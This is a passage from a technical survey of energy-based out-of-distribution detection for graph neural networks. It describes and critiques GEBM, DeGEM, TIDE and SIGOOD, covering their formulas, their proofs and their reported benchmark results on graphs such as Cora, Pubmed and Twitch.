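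The corrected density does not have a finite integral for every piecewise linear classifier, although Fuchsgruber and colleagues present a proof that it does. A first layer with 64 units, as in the GNNSafe tests, maps Cora's 1,433 features to only 64 values, so the features can change without limit in some directions while every logit stays the same. The density is constant along those directions, which makes its integral over all possible features infinite. The penalty still removes the extremely low energies, which matter more for detection.

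GEBM then computes three energies per node. All three start from logits that the network produces with the edges removed, so that at first each node depends only on its own features:

- The independent energy uses the node's own logits and nothing else.
- The local energy averages the logits over neighbours and then applies the energy formula.
- The group energy applies the formula first and then averages the energies, as GNNSafe does.

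The final score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so it is never lower than the highest of the three. Ignoring the Gaussian penalty, it is about −5.2 for the earlier pair of linked nodes with logits of 9, 0, 0 and 0, 9, 0. This is close to the local energy, while GNNSafe's averaging leaves both nodes at −9.0. GEBM's score therefore reflects disagreement between neighbours that energy propagation misses.

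The same rule means that familiar neighbours can't make a node with corrupted features look ID, the test that plain energy failed on CoraML. They also can't correct an ID node whose own energy is too high. In GNNSafe's five-node example, two steps of averaging lowered node c from −3 to −4.79, but a score of this form would keep it at −3 or higher.

GEBM needs no further training, only the Gaussian fit, an extra pass through the network without edges, and a choice of $\gamma$ and the averaging rule. It assumes homophily, and Fuchsgruber and colleagues acknowledge that ID nodes in a heterophilic graph would get high energies. Their tests cover a wider range of changes than GNNSafe's. They report that GEBM separated ID from OOD nodes best on six of seven kinds of anomaly and had the best average rank on every dataset. A good average rank suggests that a method seldom does badly, but it doesn't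 measure the size of the method's advantage.

### DeGEM: a density learned on node representations

JEM learned its density by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images sampled from the model. Doing the same on a graph would mean sampling nodes together with their neighbourhoods, which are discrete and can be very large. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the model in two. An encoder turns each node and its surroundings into a short vector $h$, and a separate network, the energy head, learns an energy $f(h)$ for each vector.

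The encoder first mixes features along the edges without any learned weights:

$$X^{(l)} = \big(\beta I + D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}\big)\,X^{(l-1)}$$

Here $D$ holds each node's number of edges and $\beta$ sets how much of its own information a node keeps. The encoder transforms the result of each step separately and joins the outputs. This suits heterophilic graphs, where a node and its neighbours carry different information, because the encoder can weight a node's own features separately from its neighbours' features. An ordinary GCN blends the two at every layer.

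The encoder is trained with the usual classification loss and a contrastive loss that needs no labels. The contrastive loss uses a copy of the graph in which the features are shuffled among the nodes, so that they no longer match the edges. It trains the encoder to tell real nodes from shuffled ones by comparing each with a summary vector of the whole graph. The encoder therefore keeps information about the graph that classification alone would not require.

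The energy head learns by minimising

$$\operatorname*{mean}_i f(h_i) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_j f(\tilde{h}_j)$$

where the $h_i$ are representations of real nodes and the $\tilde{h}_j$ are samples from the head's own density $e^{-f(h)}/Z$. DeGEM draws each sample in a fixed number of noisy steps, as JEM does, but changes a short vector instead of an image:

$$\tilde{h} \leftarrow \tilde{h} - \lambda \nabla f(\tilde{h}) + \text{noise}$$

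This loss updates only the head. If it also updated the encoder, the encoder could map every node to the same vector, which would make the density easy to learn but useless for detection.

The energy also depends on the summary vector, so the head can compare a node with the whole graph. The summary is a plain average at first, but nodes with low energy later count for more. Three nodes with energies of −2, −2 and 1 would get weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Chen and colleagues then blend these weights with equal ones.

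DeGEM's density is well defined only over the encoder's vectors, and only if $Z$ is finite, which the definition assumes. It measures how common a representation is, so two different nodes with the same representation have the same energy. Li and colleagues' objection to density scores also applies, because a different encoder gives a different density for the same graph. Chen and colleagues show that a classifier's energy fails to capture even a two-dimensional dataset of eight Gaussian clusters, which they offer as evidence that logits are a poor substitute.

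Sampling during training is the most compute-intensive part of DeGEM, but sampling short vectors takes much less compute than sampling features and edges. Feature mixing has no learned weights, so it can run once beforehand. DeGEM does not average energies at test time.

Chen and colleagues extended the usual tests to heterophilic graphs and found that earlier detectors designed for graphs did worse there than detectors that ignore the graph. They report average AUROC improvements over the best earlier methods of 6.71% on homophilic graphs and 20.29% on heterophilic ones, without training on outliers. Their method uses a different encoder and energy from GNNSafe and does no averaging, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from learning a density.

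### TIDE: keeping the joint signal from features and edges

Cross-entropy training encourages a classifier to use any cue that predicts the label, whichever part of the input it comes from. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise biology papers only from their citations. It will then give a paper with unusual text and ordinary citations a confident label and a low energy, because it has learned to ignore the text. Similarly, a classifier that relies only on the text will miss a change in the edges.

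Wang, Qiu and Huang, three of GOLD's four developers, designed TIDE to prevent this. It is the method for which they reran NODESAFE. They describe it in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. They split what the features $X$ and the edges $A$ reveal about the label $Y$ into three parts:

$$I(X, A; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y \mid Z) + I(A; Y \mid Z)$$

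Here $Z$ is the classifier's representation, and the bar means "once $Z$ is known". TIDE aims to keep in $Z$ the information that features and edges carry jointly, and to move what either carries alone into two auxiliary networks. One network takes only the features as input, and the other takes only the edges, with every node's features set to 1.

The equation holds only if features and edges are independent given $Z$, and even then it can fail. Suppose a node's features and edges are two independent fair coin flips, the label says whether they match, and $Z$ is a constant. Features and edges together determine the label, so the left side is one bit. Neither alone gives any information about the label, so every term on the right is zero. The equation therefore omits the joint information that TIDE aims to keep, unless $Z$ already contains it. It is better seen as a motivation for the training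 loss than as an identity.

The loss has three components. An information bottleneck, applied to all three networks, rewards information about the label and penalises everything else that the representation retains. For the classifier this means maximising

$$I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(X, A; Z)$$

A second term penalises any dependence between features and edges that $Z$ does not explain, and a third penalises overlap between the three representations. These quantities can't be computed exactly, so training uses approximations. The method trains three networks instead of one, but only the classifier is needed at test time, when GNNSafe averages its energies as usual.

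Wang, Qiu and Huang argue that the bottleneck makes the classifier more confident on ID nodes and leaves OOD nodes more uncertain. Their proof relies on the representations within each class becoming more alike. This does not ensure confidence, because a network that gave every node the same representation would satisfy the condition perfectly. Compression could also remove information useful for detecting OOD nodes, since a word that does not help distinguish the known classes may be the one that marks a paper as belonging to a new field.

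The experiments do favour the bottleneck. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, as they added the components to GNNSafe one at a time:

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 50.53 | 60.85 | 37.71 | 81.18 | 87.90 |
| With bottleneck | 22.20 | 37.42 | 16.85 | 67.26 | 84.93 |
| With independence penalty | 21.56 | 32.57 | 14.37 | 49.91 | 83.86 |
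| Full TIDE | 20.09 | 30.79 | 12.75 | 46.60 | 83.65 |

On the three smaller citation graphs, the bottleneck accounts for most of the gain. Separating features from edges matters mainly on Twitch, where the two are more strongly related than in the artificially altered graphs. Results on Arxiv barely improve. The paper's comparison of the bottleneck with and without averaging mixes up two graphs. The results it lists for Pubmed with averaging are nearly identical to those for Citeseer elsewhere.

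Wang, Qiu and Huang also reran GOLD and DeGEM on some of the tests. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the FPR95:

| Test | GNNSafe | GOLD | DeGEM | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, labels | 93.19 / 29.55 | 95.36 / 21.20 | 92.24 / 31.34 | 93.70 / 28.84 |
| Citeseer, structure | 79.87 / 74.45 | 78.09 / 65.98 | 94.93 / 17.49 | 91.89 / 38.41 |
| Pubmed, structure | 92.45 / 47.81 | 88.01 / 11.57 | 95.37 / 20.07 | 97.25 / 12.97 |
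| Pubmed, features | 95.18 / 27.62 | 87.28 / 6.98 | 99.63 / 1.70 | 97.44 / 12.53 |
| Amazon-Photo, features | 98.46 / 0.44 | 99.52 / 0.24 | 97.34 / 3.16 | 98.65 / 0.30 |

No method performs best on every benchmark. DeGEM is far ahead on Citeseer but slightly behind GNNSafe on Cora's label shift and on Amazon-Photo. GOLD's AUROC and FPR95 for the feature shift on Pubmed can't both be right. An FPR95 of 6.98% means that 95% of the ID nodes rank above 93.02% of the OOD nodes, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.9302, or 88.4%.

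All of these graphs are homophilic, so the table does not test DeGEM on heterophilic graphs, where it should help most. It also omits Twitch, where GOLD's published FPR95 is 1.78% and TIDE's is 46.60%. Adding TIDE's loss to DeGEM raised the AUROC in all five tests, by 3.6 points on Cora's label shift and by less than 0.1 on Pubmed's feature shift. The two losses evidently don't cancel out, even though DeGEM's contrastive loss preserves information that the labels do not need and TIDE's bottleneck removes it.

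When training included real outliers, TIDE had an AUROC of 91.5% on Twitch, compared with 95.8% for GNNSafe++. NODESAFE++ reached only 76.8% in the same rerun, although its original paper reported 98.5%, the figure reused in the GOLD paper. This gap of more than 20 points is larger than most differences between methods, so rankings that mix published and rerun figures are unreliable.

### Whole graphs

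When each input is a separate graph, such as a molecule, a detector can use energies to judge the whole graph. In *From Subtle to Significant*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) present SIGOOD, which does this at test time using only a trained GNN and unlabelled test graphs. A small network generates a "prompt", a vector that SIGOOD adds to each node's representation, and the method compares the node's energy before and after. It treats nodes whose energy rises as signs of OOD data and those whose energy falls as familiar, then trains the prompt to widen the contrast. The altered graph becomes the input to the next round, and the final loss is the graph's score. The paper's printed formula measures the change as the logarithm of the ratio of new energy to old, which has the wrong sign when energies are negative. A rise from −4 to −2 gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and would count as a fall. Wang, Fu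 and colleagues report better results than 12 competing methods across 21 datasets, which cover OOD detection (on drug molecules and proteins, among others) and the related task of finding anomalous graphs. In the OOD tests, half of the graphs were OOD, a far higher share than most deployed systems would meet.
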